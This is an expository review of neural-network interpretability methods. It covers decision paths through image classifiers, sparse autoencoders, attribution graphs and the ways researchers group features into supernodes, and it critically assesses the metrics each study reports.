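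Researchers have better evidence of how long it takes to examine features one at a time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants needed an average of 25 minutes for two features of an image model, even after the researchers simplified the rating scale to reduce cognitive load. Kim and colleagues' experts took only 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether a feature's descriptions were adequate, but they had specialist knowledge and an easier task. Even at that speed, one person would need between 205 and 254 hours to check all 16,384 features in a single layer. Participants in the study of text classifiers wanted to analyse several related features at once, which would save time only if the features were similar enough for one judgement to apply to them all.

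## How groups are traced from layer to layer

A group from one layer reflects only one stage of a calculation that runs through many layers. An input can have quite different neighbours at different layers, as the moving van did in ResNet-50. Listing an input's group at several layers gives a short record of these changes, and a person can then look for other inputs with the same record.

### Decision paths

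İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, clustered each hidden layer of a trained network separately with k-means and followed every input from cluster to cluster. They call the resulting sequence a decision path. One of their networks read handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy. They made 30 clusters in its second layer and 15 in its third, and skipped the first layer because they expected it to contain only basic image filters. Four paths accounted for 97.3% of the zeros:

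| Second-layer cluster | Third-layer cluster | Output | Share of all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 0 | 27.0% |
| 15 | 7 | 0 | 24.9% |
| 23 | 7 | 0 | 23.2% |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 22.2% |

The average images of the four second-layer clusters show four ways of writing a zero. In the third layer, all four styles are in cluster 7, so a user who looked only at that layer would learn that the network groups zeros together but not that it had separated the styles earlier. Unusual paths can also be informative. For example, a few images passed through a cluster of mostly sixes, but the network still classified them as 0.

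A path can also be traced across time steps. İrsoy and Alpaydın trained a second network to recognize digits from pen movements, one step at a time. Partway through, many 2s, 3s and 7s were in the same cluster, sharing a rounded stroke at the top right. The 7s moved to another cluster once the stroke had gone down far enough, and the 3s separated from the 2s later.

The researchers draw the paths as a Sankey diagram, in which each cluster is a node and the width of the band between two nodes shows how many inputs belong to both. The bands connect only neighbouring layers, so they don't always show where a cluster's inputs end up. Suppose 50 images reach cluster M from cluster A and 50 from cluster B, and 50 of these 100 images then get the answer 0 and the other 50 get 1. The bands have the same widths whether all of A's images get 0 or only half of them do. İrsoy and Alpaydın colour the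 bands by class, which resolves the ambiguity for the final answer. To trace longer paths, a user also needs a list of the full cluster sequences.

### Cluster paths and their four measures

Kroeger and Bindschaedler built on this work with cluster paths and proposed ways to measure the paths' quality. They run a sample of inputs through a trained network, apply k-means at each chosen layer and keep the centroids. For a new input, they find the nearest centroid at each of these layers and record its number, giving a sequence such as 4→0→0→2. Each layer's clusters are numbered separately, so cluster 0 in one layer does not correspond to cluster 0 in the next.

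Path complexity, the measure of the reader's burden mentioned earlier, is the product of the cluster counts:

complexity = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

Four layers with five clusters each allow 625 paths.

Purity is the share of inputs whose true class is the most common one on their path. If n(p, c) is the number of inputs on path p that belong to class c, and N is the total number of inputs, then

purity = (1/N) Σₚ max_c n(p, c)

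Path agreement measures stability as the share of layers in which an input stays in the same cluster after a slight change, such as added noise.

The last measure, decision-alignment faithfulness, tests whether the path predicts the model's output. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on an answer, is trained on 80% of the paths. The score is its accuracy in predicting the network's outputs for the other 20%. A high score shows that paths and outputs are associated, but not that the model uses the groups. In the earlier exam example, ink color would predict the results if everyone who wrote in blue happened to pass.

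### A planted shortcut

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether paths can expose a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs in tiny photographs, each with a coloured square at a random position. In 90% of the photographs, the square was red for a cat and blue for a dog. They clustered four layers into 2, 2, 2 and 3 groups, which allows 24 paths. One of the groups they display contains mostly photographs with blue squares, another contains mostly ones with red squares, and a third has a mixture. Someone who knew nothing about the squares could notice the pattern by looking at these photographs.

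When the researchers randomised the colours, the model's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, little better than guessing, and purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54. They took this as a sign that the paths had captured the shortcut, because purity was high only when colour predicted the animal.

But purity depends on the true labels, so it can fall because the model makes more mistakes, even if the paths describe the model as well as before. Here is an invented example with 100 images and a model that always answers "cat" for red and "dog" for blue:

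| Colours | Path | Cats | Dogs | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to animals | Red | 48 | 2 | Cat |
| Matched to animals | Blue | 2 | 48 | Dog |
| Randomised | Red | 27 | 23 | Cat |
| Randomised | Blue | 23 | 27 | Dog |

Purity is 0.96 with matched colours and 0.54 with randomised ones, as in the experiment, yet the path predicts the model's answer perfectly in both cases. In general, purity equals accuracy whenever the model gives the same answer to all the inputs on each path and that answer is the most common true class on the path. The reported purity and accuracy were nearly equal both times, as would be expected if the paths still predicted the model's answers. Calculating purity from those answers instead of the true labels would test this directly.

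A separate check suggests that the colour groups remained. For each test image, Kroeger and Bindschaedler found the 75 training images with the closest activation vectors at each layer. Even with randomised colours, over 90% of the neighbours of an image with a red square also had red squares. In pixel attribution maps, almost all the weight was inside the red and blue squares.

The fall in accuracy is better evidence than the paths that the model relied on colour, because it happened when the researchers changed the colours. The paths are useful as a clue about what to change. It is unclear how often someone would find such a clue in practice, since the researchers had planted this shortcut themselves and knew what to look for.

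### Predicting hair colour from a path

Kroeger and Bindschaedler next trained a network to sort photographs of celebrities into five classes: bald, black, blond, brown and grey hair. It was right on about 87% of test images. They clustered 10,000 training images at four layers, the last of which holds the network's five output scores, and varied how many clusters the random forest could use:

| Clusters available to the forest | Possible paths | Faithfulness |
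|---|---|---|
| 5 in the final layer only | 5 | 71% |
| 5 in each of the three earlier layers | 125 | 78% |
| 5 in each of the four layers | 625 | 81% |
| 5 in each earlier layer, 10 in the final layer | 1,250 | 88% |
| 5 in each earlier layer, 15 in the final layer | 1,875 | about 90% |

The model's answer is the class with the highest of its five output scores, so the earlier layers cannot add anything about the answer that the scores lack. They help the forest only because clustering the scores discards detail. This explains the rise from 71% to 81% more simply than the researchers' conclusion that the earlier layers provide important context about the model's decisions.

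Suppose a model produces two scores and the higher one determines its answer. The pairs (5.1, 5.0) and (5.0, 5.1) give different answers although they are only 0.14 apart, while (5.1, 5.0) and (10, 1) give the same answer although they are 6.3 apart. K-means groups by distance, so it would tend to put (5.1, 5.0) with (5.0, 5.1) and separate it from (10, 1). Clusters from earlier layers can recover some of the information this grouping loses, which fits the researchers' finding that earlier layers helped most when the final layer had few clusters.

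The 90% score therefore comes in large part from a finer description of the answer itself. The 78% score from the three earlier layers is more informative about the network's internal groups, although the last of these layers is only one step from the output scores. Such scores also depend on how evenly the answers are spread. If a model gave one answer to 60% of its inputs, a forest that ignored the paths could score 60% by always predicting that answer.

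### Reading the hair-colour paths

The 10,000 photographs followed only 131 of the 625 possible paths. The ten most common paths covered about 60% of the photographs and the top 40 covered 93%, so a person could review most of the data by looking at 40 groups.

Two paths that led to the answer "blond", 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2, differed only in the first clustered layer. The first path contained mostly women with darker blond hair against warm, earthy backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the model had misclassified as blond. The second path contained platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, and none of the images shown were misclassified. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest that the background colour and the person's sex probably caused the errors in the first path. CRAFT, another method for finding visual concepts and estimating their importance, also ranked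 warm orange hues highly for blond hair.

This suspicion is worth investigating, but the people on a path may share a background that has no effect on the model's answer. The slice discovery study in the previous section found that people often draw wrong conclusions from groups that look just as convincing. A researcher could test the suspicion by replacing the warm backgrounds with neutral ones and checking whether the model still labels the brown-haired people as blond.

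Other paths pointed to problems with the labels. One contained mostly men in business clothes with short, dark hair, whom the model classified as brown-haired. Five of the men had the label "black hair" but looked much like the rest. A user could reasonably check the labels before assuming the model was wrong.

### When a path changes

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also altered 1,000 photographs and compared path agreement with what they call accuracy. This accuracy starts at 100%, although the model classifies only about 86% of the validation photographs correctly, so it appears to measure how often the model's answer stayed the same:

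| Change to the photograph | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise (standard deviation 0.25) | 90% | 93% |
| Rotation of up to 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shift of up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All of the above except noise, plus up to 10% rescaling | 77.4% | 90.4% |

The researchers describe path agreement as an earlier and more sensitive warning than a fall in accuracy. The noise results support this only slightly, because path agreement and accuracy fell nearly together. Shifting the photographs produced a larger difference between them and accounted for most of the drop in the last row.

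A path can change even when the network's activity has barely changed, because an activation vector close to the boundary between two clusters can cross it after a tiny movement. A vector near a centroid can move much further and stay in the same cluster. Reporting how far each vector moved would help users tell a real change in the network's activity from a small movement across a boundary.

### Paths in a vision transformer

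The number of possible paths grows quickly in larger models. Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied the method to ViT-Base, a vision transformer that has twelve blocks of layers and sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes. Clustering thirteen layers into 20 groups each would allow 20¹³, or about 80 million billion, paths. They instead clustered three blocks into 20 groups each and the output layer into 100, which allows 800,000 paths.

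Their 150,000 images followed 28,712 of these paths, or 3.6%. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the images, and the 1,000 most common covered 47%. The researchers conclude that the model concentrates its activity on a small share of the possible paths.

The images are concentrated in relatively few paths, but the 3.6% figure overstates this, because 150,000 images can occupy at most 19% of 800,000 paths. If the clusters in each layer were equally large and unrelated to those in other layers, the images would occupy about 137,000 paths, nearly five times as many as they did. Some of this difference is expected, since each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's.

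The uncommon paths are a bigger problem for a person. Someone who studied the 1,000 most common paths would have seen only 47% of the images. The rest are spread across another 27,712 paths, which average fewer than three images each, too few for anyone to reliably find a pattern.

To name the clusters, the researchers compared paths that differ at exactly one layer. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, grids of images from these paths and asked for the visual feature that best distinguished each grid. At the first block, the labels included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones". At a later block, one set of paths received the labels "natural perches" and "manmade perches".

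Such a comparison isolates what one layer adds, but only for one combination of clusters in the other layers. A cluster that distinguishes natural from artificial perches among pictures of birds may distinguish something else among pictures of furniture. The prompt also required a distinguishing feature even when there was no clear one. Some labels for complete paths are too vague to be much use, such as one that begins with "forms, shapes, light" and ends with "urban, transportation, community interactions".

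### Early layers without separate groups

A path assigns a cluster number at every layer, even where the activations don't form separate groups. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) looked for peaks in the density of activation vectors, counting only those too pronounced to be chance fluctuations. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, the vectors formed a single peak at layer 34. Two peaks, one for animals and one for objects, appeared at layer 97, and peaks for individual classes emerged only around layer 140. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) first reported this pattern and places the main transition between layer 142 and layer 153, the network's last layer.

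K-means would still divide the single peak at layer 34 into as many clusters as the user requested. Two very similar images on opposite sides of an arbitrary boundary could then have different path numbers. The split carries through the rest of the path and divides one large group of images into several small ones.

Doimo found that peaks develop more gradually in a vision transformer and are already present in the middle of the network. If ViT-Base behaves the same way, its first block may have no distinct groups, and the 20 clusters there may be slices of a continuous range. Labels such as "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones" would fit that explanation. The labels could still describe the slices correctly, but they would not be evidence that the network sorts colours into 20 categories.

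### Rare paths as a sign of unfamiliar inputs

İrsoy and Alpaydın used rare paths to find unusual digits. Kroeger and Bindschaedler turned the idea into a detector for inputs unlike the training data. They trained three networks, one each on faces, house numbers, and small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested the detector on seven other kinds of image for each network. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a familiar image as more normal than an unfamiliar one, averaged 0.97 for each network. The best of three established methods averaged 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79.

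The detector uses different clusters from the readable paths. It summarises each layer's activations with six statistics, including their average and maximum, and groups the summaries with a method that can mark one as too unusual for any group. The result supports using rare combinations as a warning, but it gives little evidence that the groups make sense to people, because two images with similar statistics may look nothing alike. The researchers also chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images that supplied one of the seven test sets, which may have raised the average result across the seven.

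### How much a reader has to learn

Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not measure how much effort it takes to read paths. Multiplying the cluster counts gives the number of possible paths, but someone investigating one prediction reads only one of them.

Experiments on written rules suggest a different way to count. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply rules about which food and medicine suited imaginary aliens, and analysed answers from 367 participants. Each extra concept defined in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about one second. Repeating a term more often had no significant effect on time, and none of these changes clearly affected accuracy.

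If new concepts are also the main difficulty in reading paths, the sum of the cluster counts may be a better measure of that difficulty than their product. In the hair-colour network, the product is 625, but a reader has to learn what only 20 clusters mean. Raising the final layer from 5 clusters to 10 doubles the path complexity but adds only five clusters to learn. In the vision transformer, the sum is 160 and the product is 800,000.

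The sum works only if a cluster means the same thing on every path. If its meaning depends on the other clusters in the sequence, as it may for the bird perches, the reader has to interpret combinations, and the product becomes more relevant. A user study could settle this by asking people to describe the same cluster on several paths. The times that Lage and colleagues measured do not carry over directly, because applying a written rule is a different task from interpreting a grid of photographs.

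### From shared members to contributions

A path shows that the same inputs belong to one cluster in an early layer and another in a later layer, but not that the activity behind the first cluster produced the second. Suppose cats with red squares pass from a "red" cluster to a "furry" one. The later layer may have detected the fur from entirely different neurons, and the two clusters may share members only because the researchers put red squares on cats.

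In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) try to measure how much a cluster in one layer contributes to a cluster in a later layer. They divide images of one class into regions and use k-means to group the regions at each layer. To link two clusters, they find a direction in the earlier layer that separates the earlier cluster's regions from random images. For each region in the later cluster, they calculate whether moving its earlier activation vector slightly in that direction would bring its later activation vector closer to the later cluster's centroid. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which it would, so 45 of 50 regions gives a strength of 0.9.

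In a network that recognises tow trucks, clusters showing wheels and asphalt both contributed to a later cluster showing wheels on a road. Another network classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The tricycle's wheels and handlebars matched clusters for tricycles, but its folding hood and the background matched clusters for rickshaws from an early layer onwards. Kowal and colleagues suggest this may have caused the mistake.

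They also tested the clusters by subtracting a centroid's direction from the network's activations, using one randomly chosen cluster at each of four layers. Across 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. This test goes beyond correlation because it changes the network's activity, but random directions are a weak comparison. In layers where activations cannot be negative, all centroids tend to share a large common part, so subtracting any centroid removes some activity needed to process every image. Subtracting the centroid of an unrelated cluster would be a stricter comparison.

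There is less evidence for the links than for the clusters. Kowal and colleagues found that clusters with stronger links to a class also tended to produce higher scores for that class, but this is another correlation. Each link also describes the effect of a very small step, and a larger change could have a different effect. The method is also much slower. For a single class, it takes about 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers.

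*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) summarises each layer of a vision model as a small set of concepts and links them across layers, using attribution to estimate how much each concept contributes to later ones. It also reports that later layers more often mix information from the whole image into the vector for a single patch. Illustrating a late-layer concept with a crop of the patch where it is active may therefore leave out the part of the image that activated it.

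## How neurons and learned features are grouped

The clusters in decision paths were groups of inputs. Researchers also group the parts of a model. In the two-pixel network, for example, neurons A and D could be grouped because they responded to the same pictures. In a larger model, two parts can respond to the same inputs but push the output in opposite directions, so the grouping depends heavily on how researchers define similarity.

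### Neurons with similar class averages

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced CNNVis, an early tool for examining image classifiers. Comparing neurons on every training image would have taken too long, so CNNVis compares their average activation on each class:

aₙ(c) = (1/N_c) Σ aₙ(s)

The sum runs over the N_c training images s in class c, and aₙ(s) is the activation of neuron n on image s. One of the classifiers had 50,000 training images in ten classes, so each neuron was described by ten numbers instead of 50,000. CNNVis then groups the neurons in a layer with k-means or mean shift, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

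Class averages conceal differences within a class. Suppose three neurons respond to four photographs of trucks, two red and two white:

| Neuron | Red truck 1 | Red truck 2 | White truck 1 | White truck 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

CNNVis will group all three neurons together if their average activations on the other classes are also equal, even though P and Q are never active on the same truck.

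Liu and colleagues expected the clusters to need correction, so users can drag a neuron from one cluster to another. One expert found a detector for patches of colour among detectors for stripes and moved it to a cluster of other colour detectors. The expert also noticed that clusters in later layers were usually "pure", meaning the image patches that most strongly activated their neurons came from a single class. This suggests that the later layers separate the classes well. But grouping by class averages is poorly suited to finding any other organisation, such as one by background or viewpoint.

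CNNVis also draws the connections between clusters. If one connection between two clusters has a weight of +1 and another has −1, their average is 0, and a drawing based on that average would make the clusters look as if they barely affect each other. CNNVis therefore averages positive and negative weights separately and draws both. Researchers who group the parts of language models have since run into the same problem of opposite effects cancelling out.

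### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activation vector x as a sum of learned features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, and b is a constant vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such networks to minimise

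‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the reconstructed vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the vector (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. It can reconstruct the vector exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The total activity is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single-feature reconstruction. Over many inputs, the penalty produces features that are rarely active and often easier to describe than neurons.

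Templeton and colleagues applied the method to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The share of features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens ranged from about 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 65% in the largest.

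### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Unlike a list of 300 active features, it shows which ones contributed to the model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method for language models in 2025.

The researchers first replace each MLP, a block of neurons found in every layer of a transformer, with a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what the MLP does to its input. The researchers then freeze the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its other non-linear steps at their values for the prompt being studied. Near that prompt, every remaining effect is a simple multiplication.

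The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the logits of possible next tokens. The strength of the link from one node to another is

source activation × effect of one unit of the source on the target

This is the kind of attribution that produced the class labels in the activation atlas, but here it is applied to every pair of connected nodes. Finally, the software removes the weakest nodes and links.

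Even a pruned graph is large. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a short factual prompt routinely produces 600 to 5,000 feature nodes in Google's small Gemma-2-2B model.

### Supernodes made by hand

The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". Researchers reading such graphs by hand found that features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". Many features take part in each step, so the researchers merged those that seem to play the same role into a supernode. The resulting diagram has a few nodes that a person can follow from the prompt to the answer.

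Researchers decide which differences between features matter. They usually separate features that represent a thing from features that promote its name, labelling the groups "Texas" and "say Texas", for example. Some features in a "Texas" supernode may respond to unrelated things in other texts. Birardi and Paulo note that researchers keep these features in the group because only their behaviour relevant to the prompt matters. A supernode is therefore a group for one prompt or a family of similar prompts, and its features may belong in different groups for other prompts.

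Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that fully annotating a graph takes one to two hours. A newcomer may need much longer. The blog post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes printing the activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them over several days. Software can help with the later steps. For example, *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets users define their own clusters of features, draw links between them and change the activations of a whole cluster at once.

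Merging the wrong features can hide what they do. Suppose two features both respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on the logit of "Austin":

| Feature | Trigger | Effect on "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dallas | +2 |
| 2 | Dallas | −2 |
| Both merged | Dallas | 0 |

When the two features are merged into a supernode, they appear to have no effect. Switching off the whole supernode would seem to confirm this because the logit would stay the same, but switching off feature 1 alone would lower the logit by 2. Four automatic methods from 2026 would each treat this pair differently because they define similarity in different ways.

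### Similar descriptions

Patel and colleagues group features by what a language model writes about them. For each feature, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, receives five texts that activate it and lists of the tokens it promotes and suppresses most, and writes a short description. The same model then groups the descriptions in three steps:

1. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes and leaves out irrelevant ones.
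2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and rarely creates a new supernode.
3. It merges equivalent supernodes, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions tell the model to keep "X", "say X" and "suppress X" apart. This could separate the two Dallas features, but only if their descriptions mention their opposite effects. The instructions also treat activating texts as the main evidence, so both descriptions might just be "Dallas".

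The researchers compared their supernodes with ones made by people on 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B, using two tests. In the first, a language model reads a description of a supernode and has to pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to it. In the second, the model has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate members of the supernode.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Correct features | Correct texts |
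|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic groups because it uses the same kind of descriptions that produced them. It may also be harder for the human groups because its wrong options come from features outside every supernode. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so many of the features they left out may be relevant and make plausible wrong answers. The full pipeline grouped about 208 and left out mainly features it had classified as irrelevant. The second test is less affected by the reuse of descriptions, and the human and automatic groups did about equally well on it.

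The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In two of the three failures it missed relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. Annotating a graph cost about 5 cents for 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for about 585.

At this price, researchers can search for surprising behaviour. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model choose ten for review and found two of the ten interesting. In one, the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers although it mentions no water. Gemma continued the text with "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been planning to name a river.

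The method does not use information about where a feature lies in the network or which other features influence it. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too broad to capture the known structure of the calculation, which depends on distinctions between similar-looking number features.

### Similar responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo compare how features respond to a few variations of the original prompt. A language model extracts the main concepts and usually writes four or five probe prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The software measures each feature's activation on every word and applies fixed rules, in order:

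- If a feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes and never peaks on another, it is a detector for that word.
- If it peaks mainly on function words such as "is" or "the" and lies outside the earliest layers, it is a "say X" feature.
- If its activity is spread across the prompt, it represents a relationship.
- Most remaining features represent a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. One feature looked like a detector for "is" on the original prompt. On the probes, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as" leading up to the word "capital", so the rules classed it as "say capital". A user can trace each decision to a specific threshold, which is harder when a language model makes the decisions.

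However, the rules depend on where a feature is active, not on whether it raises or lowers a logit. The two Dallas features would therefore share a role, a name and a supernode. A feature that is active just before "Austin" but suppresses it could even be labeled "say Austin".

For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A human annotation on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, grouped 21 features into five. In the automatic version, 0.53 of the influence from input to output passed through grouped features, compared with 0.30 in the human one. This gain is modest given that the automatic version grouped nearly 22 times as many features, and the measure does not test whether the features in a group belong together.

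The researchers also tested whether they could use the groups to change the model's answer. In questions about the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas, Dallas and Austin. The automatic Dallas groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states, the human groups for 38, and random features for none. Choosing the most influential features regardless of group changed it to Austin for at most six.

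The human and automatic methods gave results too close to favour either, and both used automatic groups for the original states. A swap counted as successful if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked. The test supports the names of the groups, but a few members of each group could be producing most of the effect.

On swaps between all 50 states, the success rate was 72.8%. It was 77.8% for questions about book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. With random features, the rate never exceeded 7.6%. The researchers tuned the thresholds by hand on early examples and did not measure how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

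### Similar activating contexts

A description such as "numbers in sums" can fit many features that do different things. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, instead compare features by the contexts that activate them. They represent each feature by the token positions that activate it most, weighted in proportion to the activation. They describe each position by joining its activation vectors from all the layers, so that features from different layers can be compared.

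The distance between two features is the least work needed to turn one set of weighted positions into the other:

D(i, j) = min Σ π_pq C_pq

C_pq is the distance between position p of feature i and position q of feature j, and π_pq is the weight moved from p to q. This is the Wasserstein, or optimal transport, distance.

Suppose one feature has half its weight at position 0 on a line and half at position 2, and another has all its weight at position 1. Both have an average position of 1, so comparing averages would not distinguish them. To turn the first into the second, each half has to move a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. A standard clustering algorithm can then use the distances between features to form supernodes.

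The researchers tested the method on 200 circuits, or graphs of the features behind a behaviour, from Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. A language model described half the members of each supernode and then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture of features. In Gemma, with 50 features in five supernodes, it was right 60.5% of the time when optimal transport had formed the supernodes and 58.2% when a language model had. Optimal transport scored about two percentage points higher than the best alternative in three of four settings and tied with it in the fourth, but the 90% confidence intervals overlapped in all four.

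Cao and colleagues judged their Dallas supernodes similar to the manual ones on Neuronpedia but gave no score for the match. They have stronger evidence that the distance can detect fine differences between individual features. They chose features that respond to sums of two one-digit numbers, because a ten-by-ten grid of activations shows each feature's exact role. One feature might respond whenever the first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match ranked the optimal transport matches substantially higher than the alternatives.

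The distance between the two Dallas features would still be zero, because the same contexts activate both. Distinguishing contexts more finely does not separate features that differ only in their effects.

### Similar causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each part of a model by what activates it and how it affects the output. ADAG works with any attribution graph, but they mainly used it on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, a neuron's attribution profile has two lists of numbers. The first estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the five most likely next tokens.

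These profiles can include influences from far away in the text. In a test on 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists, A, and of their output lists, B. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2AB / (A + B)

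If A and B are both zero, the similarity is zero. The harmonic mean is high only when both values are high. For the Dallas pair, A is 1 because the triggers are the same, and B is −1 because the effects are opposite. ADAG changes B to 0, so the similarity is 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0), or 0. An ordinary average of 1 and −1 is also 0, but other pairs show the difference:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary average | ADAG |
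|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

ADAG averages these similarities over the prompts in which both neurons appear and then applies spectral clustering. This treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for neurons with strong links to one another and weak links to the rest. If S is the table of similarities and D holds each neuron's total link strength, the algorithm calculates

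L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix. The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the neurons and runs k-means on these coordinates. The user chooses the number of groups.

A similarity of zero doesn't guarantee that two neurons will end up apart, because both may have strong links to a third. The researchers therefore counted how often pairs in the same group had opposite effects on every logit. They used a set of questions about state capitals and 64 groups:

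| Method | Pairs with opposite effects | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Ordinary average, negatives set to zero | 0.5% | 0.14 |
| ADAG's similarity without dividing by D | 11.7% | 0.20 |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 10.3% | 0.02 |
| Ward's method on the joined profiles | 12.4% | −0.05 |

The harmonic mean helps, but dividing by each neuron's total link strength helps much more. Without this division, the groups also varied far more in size. ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 suggests that its groups are not sharply separated, so neurons near a boundary could easily belong in another group.

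For the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the neurons in a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this probability to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that suppressed southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%. These results fit the labels and the earlier manual analysis, but the researchers did not measure how closely ADAG's groups matched the groups made by hand.

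The researchers compared human and automatic descriptions of eight groups that people had made. A language model used each description to predict the group's attribution profile, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. On inputs, the human descriptions averaged 0.78 and the automatic ones 0.77. On outputs, the automatic descriptions scored higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. However, the researchers used the same score to pick the best of 20 automatic descriptions for each group, which gave the automatic descriptions an advantage.

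ADAG also helped to explain why a certain prompt made Llama recommend taking several pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers, which rose to 88% when the researchers switched off 13 neurons in a group labelled "pills safety redirect". Another group's label, "medication safety deflection", was coherent but misleading. It suggests that the group prevents harmful answers, but switching the group off eliminated them.

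### One concept across many features

The methods so far assume that features with the same role resemble one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows why this assumption can fail. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation vectors for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures and years also lie along smooth shapes. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's answers smoothly.

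A sparse autoencoder could represent the loop of days with a small set of features that are all active for every day, in different proportions, or with separate features for separate days. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained did something in between, with many overlapping features that each covered part of a shape. Among the features that represented years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Someone who examined only one of these features would not discover that the model represents years as a continuous range.

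Features for Monday and Thursday may have different directions, triggers and effects, and rarely be active together. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives every combination of active and inactive features a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

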